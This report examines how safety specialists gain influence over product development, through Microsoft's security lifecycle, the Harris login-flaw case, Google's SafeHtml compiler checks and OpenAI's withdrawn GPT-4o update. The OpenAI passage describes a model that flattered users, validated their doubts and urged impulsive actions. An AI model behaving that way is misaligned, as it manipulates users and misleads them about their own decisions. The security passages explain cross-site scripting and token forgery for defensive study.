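# How security, privacy, usability and clinical safety specialists won or lost influence over product development, and what could give AI safety researchers influence at frontier developers

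## What it means for safety specialists to have influence

Companies that build technology employ people whose main job is to prevent their products from harming anyone. These safety specialists work on security, privacy, ease of use, patient safety and, more recently, the behaviour of AI models. Most of them do not build the product. Product teams of engineers and managers do that, and they normally control the schedule too. Their superiors usually judge them on shipping. In many different industries, specialists find dangers that can't be fixed without delaying a launch or making a feature worse, and someone has to decide what to do. Specialists have influence when they can change what the company builds, when it ships or whether it ships at all, and the evidence for that influence is a decision that would have gone differently without them.

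OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such decision in more detail than companies usually give. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing to update GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The automated tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some in-house experts who tried it before launch thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the results from tests and users, and launched the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

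The testers had not foreseen all this. Some worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Still, their place in the process mattered because they could raise concerns but had no veto, which is the power to stop a release unless someone more senior overrules it. OpenAI allowed certain safety evaluations to block a launch, mostly those that checked for direct harm by a malicious user. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. OpenAI later committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the user metrics look good.

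### The specialists

Security engineers build systems that stay dependable despite attacks, mistakes and bad luck. They spend much of their time thinking like attackers to find a product's weak points before a thief or spy does.

Privacy by design is the principle that companies should build privacy protection into a product from the start. *The 7 Foundational Principles*, from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, includes preventing privacy violations before they happen and making privacy the default setting, which protects even users who never open the settings menu.

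*Usability*, a page from the web's main standards body, W3C, gives the international definition of usability as the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which particular users reach particular goals in a particular environment. The related work in medical equipment is called human factors engineering, and its practitioners design devices around what people can see, remember and do, including the errors they make.

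Clinical safety staff try to prevent health software from injuring patients, which could happen if, for example, it showed a doctor the wrong record. Under English health standards, a trained clinician called a clinical safety officer oversees and approves the safety assessment of a health software product.

AI safety researchers study how AI models could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, develop training methods that make models behave as intended, and look for signs that a model deceives its users or developers. The researchers with the most at stake work at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have a harder time proving a point than some specialists in other fields. A security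 engineer can often demonstrate a flaw by breaking into the product, but an AI safety researcher may have only a worrying test score or, like OpenAI's testers, an impression that something is wrong.

### What power consists of

Companies can give specialists several kinds of power, separately or together. A veto is the most visible. It usually works through a release gate, a review that a product must pass before it ships or moves to the next stage, and specialists probably lose some goodwill each time they use it. A line of appeal to top management or the board lets specialists take a dispute to someone who is not responsible for the schedule. A budget lets them fix a problem with their own engineers instead of asking for the product team's. Access to information is easy to overlook and arguably comes before everything else, since nobody can object to a launch they have not heard about.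 Protection from dismissal makes objecting less risky. Finally, some specialists control tools that other engineers must use, such as the system that assembles and releases all of a company's code, which lets them change many products without winning an argument over each one.

American prosecutors weigh a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge the company, so they need to tell whether its compliance officers have real power or only appear to. Compliance officers, who try to keep a firm within the law, are in much the same position as safety specialists because the firm pays them to object to things it wants to do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to probe whether a programme exists only on paper. They are to ask whom the compliance staff report to, whether these staff have a direct line to the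 board, whether senior managers sit in when they meet the board, what happened to their requests for money, what data they can see, and how their pay and rank compare with those of other departments.

European law gives one kind of specialist most of these powers. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires public authorities, and companies whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer. The company must involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data. It must provide resources and access, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. But the officer's tasks are to inform, advise, monitor and cooperate with the regulator, and they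 don't include the power to stop a product. If the officer warns that a planned product breaks the law, the chief executive can still ship it and risk action by the regulator.

It is hard to say how much each power helps, because the research is thin and most of it concerns workplace safety, which protects employees and not customers. INSHPO, an international network of safety practitioners' organisations, retrieved 58 articles and found only two that met its top standard of evidence. Both were construction studies that linked having a qualified in-house safety professional to fewer deaths and injuries. The same review suggested that these professionals add less when they cannot influence senior decision makers. Similarly, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) found that senior managers can improve safety outcomes. But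 according to RMIT's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry*, safety staff typically don't have much authority, so they have to persuade the managers who do. *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) identified 25 factors that shape the job, and found that authority was only one of four ways safety professionals relate to colleagues, alongside challenge, influence and alliance. It reviewed more than 100 publications, but *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022) points out that it mainly showed how little empirical work exists on what safety professionals do.

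A company also has to choose where to put its specialists. A central team sits outside the product teams, sets rules and reviews their work. It can risk being unpopular, but it tends to hear about problems late, and its few members have to cover many products. An embedded specialist works inside a product team and hears about problems early, but usually reports to a manager who wants to ship.

The oil company BP shows that where safety specialists work and whom they report to are separate choices. Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP ran its sites as more or less freestanding businesses. Head office checked that they met cost-cutting targets but, according to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, did not centralise the management of process safety risk. BP named a new safety chief after that explosion and another in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout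 in the Gulf of Mexico. A spokesman told Claims Journal (2010) that the 2010 appointee, Mark Bly, would have a stronger role than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business unit could intervene when practices fell short. BP's safety engineers already worked inside the business units but answered to the unit leaders. According to ENR's *BP Toughens Safety Culture*, they would now stay in the units but answer to Bly, who reported to the chief executive. BP made these promises while in disgrace, and they don't show that the new arrangement worked, but they do amount to an admission that earlier safety chiefs had too little authority.

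### Four mechanisms

Sociologists look for two sources of organisational change, which *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes as "jolts" from outside and action by people inside. Regulation and incidents mostly come from outside, while hiring and tooling mostly come from inside. Each could change a product decision in a different way.

Regulation covers laws, regulators' approvals and consent orders. A consent order is a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties set by a regulator, with penalties for breach. Regulation works by making companies lose money when they ignore the specialist. Its strength ranges from requiring a document that nobody reads to forbidding the sale of a product until the specialist's work is done and a regulator has accepted it.

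One route to influence is hiring more specialists, or more senior ones. More people can examine more products and find more dangers, and a senior enough hire takes part in the meetings where the company makes decisions. But hiring specialists does not oblige anyone to act on the dangers they find. Specialists who are hard to replace have some extra leverage because they can threaten to leave.

Tooling is software, libraries, tests and training methods that build a safety practice into ordinary engineering work. It typically produces safe defaults, which are designs where the easiest way to build or use something is also the safe way. An engineer who uses the company's standard component gets the protection without anyone having to meet to discuss it. Tooling only helps with dangers that someone understands well enough to write into code.

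Incidents (breaches, injuries, scandals and near misses) change how likely executives think a harm is and how damaging they think it would be. For a while, they also make it easier to get money and attention for prevention. OpenAI made its new commitment on behaviour problems in response to an incident, and BP appointed both of its safety chiefs in response to incidents. Because memories can fade, an incident may matter most for what people set up in the months after it, such as a reporting line, a tool or a law.

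### Decoupling, and the people who work against it

Any of these mechanisms can produce activity without changing a product. Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who can introduce a formal structure to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. They distinguish policies that have little to do with daily practice from policies that staff follow faithfully but that have little to do with the outcome. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the second form, a gap between means and ends, has become more common because demands for transparency have made it embarrassing for organisations to ignore their own policies openly. This form is common where outcomes are hard to measure,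 as they are in much safety work.

A hypothetical company that makes a messaging app has a safety review team of eight under a vice-president. Policy requires the team to review every new feature, and product managers submit a form for each one about a week before launch. One form describes a feature that shows a user's location to all their contacts. The reviewer marks it "high concern" because a stalker may be among the contacts, and proposes that the feature be off by default. The product manager ticks a box to acknowledge the concern and ships on schedule with location sharing on. At the end of the year, the team reports 140 completed reviews and full compliance with policy, but none of the reviews delayed or changed a feature. A ninth reviewer would not have made a difference, but a shared location component that was off by default might have.

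Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice for different reasons. The gap could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone planning it. The remedy depends on the cause. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) lists commercial incentives, suppressed voice and weak authority as plausible explanations of the gap in technology companies. A veto would help with weak authority, and protection from dismissal would help with suppressed voice, but neither changes what the company earns by shipping. De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018), in *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation*, remark that researchers have studied decoupling since the late 1970s but have learned little about how such gaps close.

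One account of influence focuses on individuals. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), a study of AI ethics staff, points out that decoupling leaves nobody accountable for turning principles into outcomes, but also gives individual employees a lot of discretion. For example, an engineer who adjusts a ranking system to fit a new content policy has to decide what the policy means in practice. People who use this discretion to change their organisation from within are known as institutional entrepreneurs. They try to replace an existing practice with a new one and get colleagues to take it for granted. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) uses a related term, "tempered radicals", for insiders who push for change while keeping their place in the company.

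Specialists mostly work by building coalitions and describing what they want in terms of what the business already wants. Usability designers have presented a neglected group of users as an untapped market, and privacy and security staff have presented their concerns as business risks or quality defects. Some security specialists built code-testing tools and hoped that engineers would adopt them if they were easy to use and helpful. Ahlawat and colleagues describe every step of this work as precarious, and it often ends in one-off changes. A specialist who argues only from business value also has little basis for opposing a harm that costs the business nothing, and the study's interviews support this.

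### How to tell whether a specialist has influence

Headcount, titles and published policies are the easiest signs of influence to count, but they are also the easiest for a company to provide, and they earn it credit with regulators, journalists and customers whether or not any product changes. Ahlawat and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether a team establishes its practices from whether those practices affect products. Counting rejected advice is a somewhat better measure of influence. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors, who check automated systems for harmful behaviour, said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. However, that 80% would include an auditor who had only one recommendation out of fifty rejected.

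A better measure is the one the U.S. Department of Justice gives its prosecutors, who ask whether any deals were "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized as a result of compliance concerns". The equivalent for a product is a release that the company changed, delayed or cancelled because a specialist objected. Prosecutors can press a company for its records, but everyone else depends on what the company chooses to publish. It has little reason to publish these cases, because disclosing a cancelled release would reveal its plans and a written safety objection would help anyone who later sues.

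Even a complete list would need careful interpretation. A team that blocked nothing all year may be powerless, or product managers may have learned what it objects to and stopped proposing it. A launch can be delayed for several reasons at once, with a safety objection being only one of them. The cases that become public often follow a failure, as OpenAI's did, so the available record probably overstates how often specialists lose. Outsiders can check changes to default settings and to the product itself, including whether they are still there years later. But the evidence of who inside the company brought about those changes is mostly interviews, court papers and the accounts of former employees.

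## Security at Microsoft: the 2002 memo, the decline and the second overhaul

Microsoft has twice reorganised its work to give security more weight, in 2002 and again in 2024. Attackers had embarrassed the company shortly before each overhaul, and each time its most prominent leader told every employee to put security ahead of other goals. The first overhaul changed what Microsoft shipped. But one of its specialists says that in 2017 he reported a dangerous flaw in a login product and could not get it fixed, even though the product team agreed it was a huge issue.

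### The worms and the memo

In 2001 Microsoft already had a small group of security specialists called the Secure Windows Initiative, which worked with one development team after another. In a retrospective Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary, Michael Howard, a member of the group, wrote that this went well but could not scale. The teams kept asking the same questions, so he and a colleague wrote a book to answer them. Steve Lipner, who later described the process with Howard, said in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the group had relied on training and on helping teams review their designs and code. Towards the end of 2001, it concluded that the coming versions of Windows needed more.

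Two worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, hit Microsoft products that year. Code Red and Nimda led some customers to reconsider using Internet Information Services, Microsoft's web server. Howard could feel the company changing. In October the security team for .NET, Microsoft's platform for building software, showed him bugs so alarming that they stopped development to train everybody and look for more. In December he spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's founder, and gave him the book. Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, had meanwhile been working on a plan for the whole company. Gates announced the plan, Trustworthy Computing, in a memo to all employees in January 2002. When employees faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, he wrote, "we need to choose security".

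The worms made Microsoft listen to its security specialists, but the specialists also had a book, a training course and a trial run with .NET ready by then.

Following the memo disrupted product development at Microsoft. During the security training, work on the forthcoming Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly one year later trustworthy computing a work in progress* (2003). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives the fullest account of what the company did. In these "security pushes", whole product groups, including the people who wrote the documentation, took training and then searched their code for flaws. Lipner and Howard admit that the pushes squeezed work that should have been spread throughout development into a short period, that they upset plans and schedules, and that they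 would have been much harder without active support from top management.

In late 2002 and early 2003, the Secure Windows Initiative also carried out the first Final Security Review, on Windows Server 2003. The review significantly affected the settings the product shipped with, which is fairly direct evidence of influence.

### The lifecycle, stage by stage

Microsoft then turned the emergency effort into a standing procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that he and his colleagues briefed the senior leadership, got its approval and launched the lifecycle in July 2004.

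It begins when a product team is still deciding what to build. The team asks the central security team for a security advisor, called the "security buddy" inside Microsoft, who reviews the plans and tells the team what it must do before the product can ship. The advisor stays with the product until release and warns the team's managers if security work falls behind. Advisors therefore see problems as early as an embedded specialist would, but still belong to the central team.

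During design, the product team does threat modelling. For each component, it lists what the software must protect, the interfaces an attacker could use to reach it, the harm an attacker could do and how likely that is. It then chooses a countermeasure for each threat. In a mail server, for example, the stored messages are an asset, the connection that accepts incoming mail is an interface, and a malformed message that lets its sender take over the server is a threat. The team also records the product's attack surface, meaning everything exposed to an attacker by default, and is supposed to question each addition to it. Features that few customers need should be off by default. Members of the central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the lifecycle, although bug counts understate its value because it prevents many bugs from being introduced.

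While the engineers write code, they follow standards that discourage error-prone constructions. They run scanning tools that flag likely flaws in the code, and fuzzing tools that feed a program invalid input to see what breaks. Microsoft had invested heavily in its scanners, the oldest of which were PREfix and PREfast. The scanners were good at finding buffer overruns, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, but they missed other errors, so the lifecycle still required people to read the code.

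Once the product is functionally complete and outside users are trying it, the team holds a security push, with further code review and testing. The timing is partly accidental, since Windows Server 2003 was at that stage when the first push began. Microsoft kept the timing because it let the team examine both the finished version and any old code carried over from previous versions.

The central team conducts the Final Security Review two to six months before the software is complete, so that nobody from the product team judges their own work. The product team fills in a questionnaire and gives an interview. The reviewers re-examine bugs that were first classed as security problems and later judged harmless, since a team under deadline pressure might be tempted to cheat when reclassifying them. They check whether the product withstands attacks recently found in similar software, and for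 a major release they also try to break in themselves. If they find a pattern of flaws, they are supposed to send the team back to an earlier stage to fix the cause.

This was a release gate, but it may not have given the reviewers a veto. Lipner and Howard write that the review is "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and that it gives the product team and top management an overall picture of how well the software would withstand attack. On that description, a bad review mattered because top management would act on it.

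After release, product teams issue fixes for newly reported flaws and work out what went wrong, so that they can improve the tools and training.

The lifecycle applied to any software that customers would probably use to handle personal or sensitive information, use in a business or other organisation, or connect to a network. It exempted stand-alone products such as games for very young children. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that the lifecycle was mandatory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped, and that the order came from Gates and Steve Ballmer, then the chief executive. Engineers on covered products had to take security training every year, and Microsoft tracked attendance up to the vice-presidents.

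### Did it make the software safer?

Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins Microsoft issued in the year after releasing Windows 2000, which predated the lifecycle, with those for Windows Server 2003, the first operating system built with most of it. A bulletin is a public notice of a flaw and its fix. Naraine reports 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of about 61%. Other counts differ somewhat. An earlier Microsoft post counted only bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days and reported a drop from 40 to 9. In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard put the first-year reduction in critical or important vulnerabilities at 63%.

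Lipner and Howard say it is too early for conclusive claims, because the samples were small and the periods short. There are other reasons for caution. Microsoft had no severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it had to assign them afterwards. In 2003 it also began issuing updates in regular batches, which may have changed how many fixes went into each bulletin. The people reporting the improvement had also designed the process.

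Still, the drop was large on every count. The web server is a good test case because it had been such a weak point during the worm attacks. Microsoft released a new version with Windows Server 2003 and issued only one security bulletin for it in the next two years. The flaw was in a component that was off unless a customer installed it. A specialist's decision about default settings could have produced that result.

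### A new home for the central group

In 2014 Microsoft broke up the central Trustworthy Computing group, which had led this work for more than a decade. Its privacy staff went to engineering and legal departments, and the rest moved into the Cloud and Enterprise Division. Scott Charney, who led the group, defended the change in Microsoft's *Looking Forward*. He described himself as "the architect of these changes" and denied that the company was losing interest. He argued that the old processes suited boxed products that shipped every three years, while Microsoft now ran online services that it changed constantly. He said the move would put his people inside the division that mattered most for the future of security, and that they would still run the lifecycle for the whole company.

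Charney had a point, because a review two to six months before a product is complete doesn't fit a service that is never complete. Mark Cartwright, who worked on the lifecycle, says in the anniversary retrospective that cloud development forced major changes to the lifecycle's methods for rating bugs and modelling threats.

The risk was that the specialists would now belong to the organisation whose products most needed independent criticism. That organisation was also under pressure to move quickly. Satya Nadella, who became chief executive in 2014, staked the company on its cloud business, Azure, which was far behind Amazon's. The reorganisation made the product side's priorities harder for the specialists to escape, but it can't be blamed for everything that followed. The lifecycle continued, and former employees mostly blame pay and the race with Amazon.

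### Andrew Harris and the login flaw

A 2024 ProPublica investigation described the best-documented failure of this period. Harris worked in a Microsoft unit that responded to hacks of the company's most sensitive customers. While investigating a puzzling 2016 attack, he found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, a product that let employees sign on once to use nearly every program they needed, including cloud programs.

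The product ran on a customer's own server. When an employee signed on, the server issued a digital token confirming their identity and signed it with a private key. Cloud services accepted any token with a valid signature, so an intruder who got into the server could copy the key and forge tokens for anyone in the organisation, including the users with the most access. The forged tokens looked legitimate, so they left little trace. Harris later learned that they also bypassed multifactor authentication, which is meant to stop someone who has only a stolen password by requiring an extra step, such as entering a code sent by text message.

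He took this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need fixing. Its staff had once seen themselves as the conscience of the company, and former employees told ProPublica that product divisions became more responsive to them after the Gates memo, but that influence had since faded. The centre had too few people for the hundreds or thousands of reports it received each month. Dustin Childs, who had worked there, said that staff learned to look for ways to mark a case "won't fix", and often postponed fixes until the next version of a product, which could be years away. They also rejected reports on the grounds that a flaw did not cross a "security boundary", a term that had no formal definition at the time.

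The staff gave Harris the same answer, arguing that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server and that this was the security boundary that mattered. He thought they had missed that a single break-in at a poorly maintained server would now expose everything the customer had moved to the cloud.

Harris then asked the team that managed the product to have Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until it had a permanent solution. By his account, a product manager answered that a warning would alert attackers, and that government employees would have to sign in twice and could no longer use their mandatory smart cards to reach the cloud. That might alienate the federal government just as Microsoft was pursuing a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract, and Microsoft would lose an advantage over its rival Okta, whose users had to sign on twice. Harris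 recalled the manager calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

The people who made such decisions had little to gain from agreeing with him, because product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who joined the response centre in 2016, said an Azure employee could be promoted for the next shiny feature but not for fixing many security bugs.

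Microsoft had two more chances to reconsider when outsiders publicised the attack. In 2017 the security company CyberArk described it and showed how to carry it out, and in 2019 researchers from another firm, Mandiant, released tools for it. Harris raised the matter again with the centre, the product team and his superiors. "There's no place to go," he told ProPublica. One of his superiors was a vice-president in the Azure organisation who also oversaw the response centre, so an appeal against the centre's decision went back to the cloud business.

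When he told the New York Police Department about the weakness, it agreed to turn the feature off. He left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian state hackers had used the weakness, among other methods, to take data from American federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the same feature, and in 2022 it began offering its long-term replacement.

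Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. A spokesperson said the assessment of the issue had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus, and that the company weighs customer disruption, how easily attackers could exploit a flaw and what other protections exist. Some evidence supports the claim of consensus. CyberArk's researcher said that when his firm raised the problem in a private group of security experts, the others asked what the big deal was. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that attackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then.

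Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security, so he has a professional interest as well as an old grievance. Three former colleagues, speaking anonymously, remembered him complaining at the time about the product team's refusal, which supports his claim that he raised the issue and lost. The evidence for the manager's exact reasons, especially the phrase about a business decision, is mostly Harris's memory. Refusing to switch off a feature that government staff relied on could have been a defensible judgement. Leaving most customers without a warning is harder to defend, since the police department chose to protect itself once it was warned.

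Even if the lifecycle had worked perfectly, it might not have helped Harris, because the flaw he found was in a product that customers already used and that was long past any release gate. After release, a specialist had to rely on an overworked response centre and the goodwill of the product team.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. They had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had intended to retire in March 2021. As in Harris's case, whoever held the key could forge the proof of identity that the system trusted. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the hackers use it to open business and government mailboxes too.

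The case went to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the Biden administration had set up to investigate major incidents. The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which could see the suspicious activity only because it paid extra for a premium service with better logs. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the key was stolen, told the Board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it only the following March, after repeated questions.

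The Board attributed these failures to a pattern of decisions that reflected a corporate culture of giving low priority to security investment and risk management. It wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a plan with dates and hold senior officers to it. In a recommendation much like Gates's request 22 years earlier, it also suggested that Microsoft consider giving security priority over new cloud features until security had substantially improved, so that the two would not compete for engineers.

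On 20 January 2025, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon, another Chinese hacking group (TechTarget, *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*). Senators have asked the department to bring the Board back (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a new board that could subpoena witnesses and would investigate attacks by AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

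### The Secure Future Initiative

Nadella responded to the Board in May 2024 with a memo, Microsoft's *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024). He told employees who had to choose between security and another priority to "do security", and called for faster work on the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme already under way.

This time Microsoft backed its message with more formal measures. The Verge Today reported that the company was adding a deputy chief information security officer to each product team and tying part of its top leaders' pay to security. In August 2024 Microsoft made security a required topic in all employees' performance reviews. The reviews affect bonuses, but GeekWire noted that the company would not say by how much. By April 2025 senior management was reviewing the initiative's progress every two weeks and the board every quarter, according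 to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025).

Microsoft has already loosened part of this. Employees used to have to answer a question about what they had done to make the company more secure. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, a repost of a Verge newsletter, reported that Microsoft dropped the question in late 2025 and now asks each employee for at least one goal focused on security. People Matters noted that security was the only priority that remained compulsory. The new rule probably takes less effort to satisfy than the old one, though neither version shows how serious the consequences are for an employee who misses a security goal.

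The leadership also changed in February 2026, when Charlie Bell, who had rallied the company behind the initiative, moved to a role in engineering quality. Nadella (2026) wrote in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that Bell had wanted to return to hands-on engineering. His successor, Hayete Gallot, came from a customer role at Google Cloud and had earlier worked in engineering and sales at Microsoft. She reports directly to Nadella and is also responsible for the security products Microsoft sells. Security staff can point to the revenue from those products, but selling them can also tempt the company to charge for protection. Microsoft charged extra for the State Department's logs and for the tool it released after SolarWinds to detect forged tokens.

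Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the initiative's fourth, reported that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods protected 99.97% of the company's combinations of user and device, and that the company had removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. It also reports that default settings prevented 83% of the company's pipelines, the automated systems that build and deliver software, from fetching components from unapproved sources, and that more than 99% of full-time employees had completed the required training.

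All these numbers come from Microsoft. The training figure is weak evidence, since people can finish a course and change nothing about how they work. The figures on access and defaults are more persuasive because they describe changes to systems, and those changes address weaknesses much like the ones the Chinese hackers used.

### What the first overhaul lacked

The 2002 memo made security the priority, and the lifecycle gave security specialists a role in development, but neither changed how product managers were rewarded for shipping. This mattered less while Gates and Ballmer backed the specialists, because a team that resisted a security review risked trouble with them. After Nadella made catching up with Amazon the company's main goal, the review procedure survived, but fewer people had a reason to defer to it. The tools lasted better than the specialists' influence, and compiler settings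 introduced in those years still protect programs written by people who may never have heard of the memo.

The second overhaul supplies some of what was missing. Leaders now have some money at stake, and directors review security every quarter. A specialist with Harris's problem could take it to a deputy security chief and have it recorded in a central risk register, which would make it harder for a product team to let the matter drop. But a deputy chief attached to a product group is under the same pressure as Charney's people were after 2014, and Microsoft has published nothing showing that these deputies can stop a release. The arrangement also depends on the chief executive. Nadella was in charge during both the neglect and the repair, and the outside body that pushed him towards the repair no longer has any members.

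Microsoft's progress reports give figures for controls and training but do not describe any products that the company delayed or changed because a security specialist objected. One of the few public accounts of a release decision since the second overhaul began concerns Grok Code Fast 1, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Microsoft added to its coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2025. An anonymous employee told The Verge that Microsoft released it after "a rushed security review" and over the engineers' objections. This is one person's complaint about one product, but it came more than a year after Nadella had told all employees to prioritize security.

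## Security at Google: making the safe way the easy way

The compiler settings that Microsoft introduced in the 2000s outlasted its security specialists' authority. Google's security engineers have relied much more heavily on tools of that kind. They maintain libraries that product teams build with, and they have added checks to the compiler, the program that processes engineers' code before it can run. Code that uses certain dangerous functions directly doesn't compile, and an engineer who needs one of them has to ask a security specialist. For some kinds of flaw, then, the product team has to convince the specialist, whereas under Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle the specialist had to get the product team to change its plans.

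Christoph Kern, a Google security engineer, explains the reasoning in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024). Companies had tried to prevent common flaws by training engineers, and to catch the rest with reviews and tests. But a large web application can have hundreds of places where the same mistake is possible, and even an engineer who understands the danger will make it somewhere. Testing finds only a fraction of these mistakes. Kern concludes that engineers' tools should make the mistake impossible, or nearly so.

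### How a search box lets an attacker in

In a script-injection attack, usually called cross-site scripting, an attacker gets their own program to run inside someone else's web page. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) gives the example of a search page at app.com that repeats the user's search words. The page takes the words from its web address and inserts them through a browser property called innerHTML, which treats whatever it receives as HTML, the code that describes web pages. The page works correctly when someone searches for "shoes".

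The attacker posts a link to app.com in which the search words are HTML for an image that does not exist, with a command to run if the image fails to load. When a victim clicks the link, app.com inserts this HTML into its page, the image fails to load and the browser runs the command. Browsers normally stop one site's programs from reading another site's data, but this command is part of app.com's own page. It can therefore read the victim's cookies for app.com, which may include the one that keeps the victim logged in, and send them to the attacker.

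The mistake is easy to spot in a ten-line example. In a real application, the text may pass through several servers and a database first, and the engineer who displays it may not know whether anyone has made it safe.

Most programming languages represent both a search term and a finished piece of HTML as strings of characters, so a compiler can't tell them apart. Google's security engineers therefore created a separate type, SafeHtml, for HTML that is safe to display. The compiler rejects code that writes to innerHTML directly, and the replacement function accepts only SafeHtml. Only a few approved functions can produce SafeHtml, so engineers can't simply relabel a string. One accepts text that the engineer typed into the program, which an attacker can't alter. Another is a sanitiser, which removes anything that might run as a program. Engineers can also use templates that make each inserted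 value safe automatically.

The engineer who builds the search page would pass the search words through the sanitiser, which would strip out the attacker's command. The victim would probably see nothing worse than a broken image. An engineer who forgets this step immediately gets a compiler error, with suggested corrections to the code where possible. Accepting the suggestion is often the quickest way to get back to work.

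### Who approves the exceptions

When the approved functions can't do what a product needs, engineers can use a function that turns any string into SafeHtml without checking it, but only after a security expert has reviewed their code. Members of the team that maintains the checks take turns reviewing. The reviewer first makes sure that no approved function would work, then checks that the code is simple enough for them to be confident it is safe, and may ask for changes. If the reviewer agrees, the file goes on a central list of exemptions that the compiler follows. Otherwise the reviewer points the engineer to the right function.

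This gives the specialists a veto over small pieces of code. Engineers rarely ran into this veto, and it would probably not have lasted long if they had run into it every day. Wang and colleagues counted an average of fewer than eight requests a week between October 2018 and February 2019, when Google's engineers were submitting around 10,000 changes involving JavaScript each week. Many of the early requests came from a campaign to clean up old code, and the reviewers approved most of those without difficulty. Almost all the refusals come from a compiler, so the specialists presumably lose less goodwill than they would by objecting in meetings.

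The specialists also avoided conflict with teams over existing code. Making every team stop and rewrite its old code would have been too disruptive, so whenever the specialists introduced a new check, they automatically exempted code that already broke it. Some teams then cleaned up their old code, while others waited for it to be replaced during normal development. By the end of 2020, Google had more than a million JavaScript files, and fewer than 1% of them had an exemption.

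Before making the checks compulsory in early 2018, the specialists tried them on projects that volunteered. One was among Google's most actively developed web applications, with a few tens of engineers working on its user interface. It had 10 relevant script-injection flaws in the year before it adopted the approach, 2 in the year of the changeover and 1 in the year after. Wang and colleagues write that these results convinced them to extend the approach to the whole company, though they do not say who else had to agree.

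### The flaws that remained

Those numbers are small and come from a team that was keen to take part. The company-wide evidence is less direct, because Google did not run a controlled experiment. Wang and colleagues counted flaws reported by outside researchers, whom Google pays for finding them. From 2018, script injection in the browser fell steadily as a share of high-priority reports. A growing proportion of the remaining cases came from old code that was exempt from using the new functions, even though the amount of exempt code was shrinking. The second trend is more convincing, because a general improvement in Google's security should have helped old and new code alike.

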